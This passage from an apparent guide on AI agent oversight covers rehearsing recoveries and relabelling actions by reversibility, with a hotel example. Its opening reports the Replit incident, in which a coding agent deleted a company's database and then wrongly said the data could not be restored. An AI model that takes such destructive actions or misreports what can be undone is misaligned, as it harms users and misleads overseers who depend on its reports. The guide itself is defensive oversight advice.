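Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin is the source for what the agent said, but SaaStr's detailed account is consistent with his posts. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying but also says it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so a wrong guess would explain the agent's statement equally well. Replit later gave its agent access to that documentation.

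The practical problem is the same whether the agent lied or guessed. SaaStr says the agent's statement nearly stopped the company from recovering its data. A user who believes nothing can be done may rebuild the data by hand or miss the deadline for undoing the action.

Overseers should also check an agent's claim that an action can be undone or has been undone. After a serious mistake, an overseer should stop the agent so that it can't overwrite the remaining copies, then ask the provider which copies it still has. If the agent reports a successful recovery, someone should open the restored data.

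### Rehearsing a recovery

A rehearsal should resemble the real emergency as closely as it safely can:

1. Write down the claim, for example "the agent can refund any charge under 500 dollars within a day, at no more than 15 dollars in fees".
2. Take the action on a test record, then have a colleague make a legitimate change to the same record.
3. Reverse the action with the credentials that will really be used. If the night manager would have to restore a volume, an engineer with full access shouldn't do it in the rehearsal. Use the real route as well, since Railway's dashboard delayed deletions when its route for software did not.
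4. Check that the mistake is gone and that the colleague's change has survived. Include state that doesn't appear on the screen, such as the merge markers that Git lost.
5. Repeat with a fault at each of the four points, including a lost connection during the reversal.
6. Measure the time from discovering the mistake to finishing the repair, along with staff hours and fees.

Recovery sometimes takes more than one reversal. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring an app's live database doesn't restore its code, and vice versa. A company that rehearses restoring only the database could come out of a real recovery with last week's data and a newer program that can't use it.

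The hotel could rehearse its four recoveries like this:

| Tool call | Rehearsal | The mistake is gone if | Later work survives if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking | Move a test booking, have the front desk add a note about a late arrival, then move it back | The old dates and room have returned | The note is still there |
| Charges the card | Charge the hotel's own card 1 dollar, drop the confirmation, retry, then refund | The statement shows one charge and one refund | A separate purchase on the card is unaffected |
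| Emails the guest | Cancel a message to a staff address during the ten-minute delay | The message never arrives | Other waiting messages still go out |
| Deletes the storage volume | Disconnect a test volume, then reconnect it on day 29 | Every file opens | Files that staff created elsewhere since then are intact |

The email rehearsal tests only the delay.

A few successes don't prove that a recovery is reliable. If each attempt at a reversal independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 20 successes, a failure rate of 14 percent is still plausible, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Repeating an identical test adds little evidence, so the hotel should vary the conditions, for example by testing a partly refunded charge, an expired card and a booking that two people have edited.

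### When to change a label

The result of a rehearsal should decide whether the action keeps its class.

| Result | Change to the label |
|---|---|
| The earlier state returns exactly, later work survives, and the agent needs no help | Keep R1 |
| A difference remains, but the responsible party accepts it and the cost has a known limit | Move from R1 to R2 |
| The reversal needs someone with more access, another company's help or an unpredictable amount of work | Move to R3 |
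| The reversal erases later work | Move to R3, unless the harness can detect that work and stop |
| Nobody can recover the data or compensate for the loss | Move to R4 |

An action should also be treated more strictly if reversing it works but takes too long. If reconnecting a volume takes six hours and the front desk can manage without it for only two, the agent should ask before disconnecting it.

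A duplicate created by a retry after a lost confirmation is a different kind of failure. The action's reversibility class can stay the same, because it is based on the call succeeding as requested. But the operator should turn off automatic retries until the service uses idempotency keys to prevent duplicates. If nobody could undo a duplicate, a person should decide whether to try again.

One failed recovery rehearsal is enough to move an action to a stricter class. If the cause of the failure is easy to recognise, the stricter class can be limited to cases where that cause is present. Moving an action to a less strict class should require a successful rehearsal under the conditions listed in the record.

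Labels also need upkeep, because a recovery that worked in March may not work in June. The company should repeat the rehearsal after any of these changes:

- The tool's maker releases a new version or adds an argument.
- Someone changes the agent's permissions, or the person who would carry out the recovery leaves.
- The provider changes how long it keeps old data, or the company changes its plan.
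- A real recovery fails or takes longer than expected.

The people who make such changes may not know that they affect recovery. Replit keeps 28 days of history for live databases on its Pro plan and seven on its cheaper Core plan. A customer who downgrades loses the longer window, so an accountant who switches plans to save money could make a two-week-old mistake permanent without changing the agent at all. Some changes will go unannounced, so the company should also repeat the rehearsals on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. If a rehearsal is overdue, the harness should treat the action as though the reversal didn't exist.
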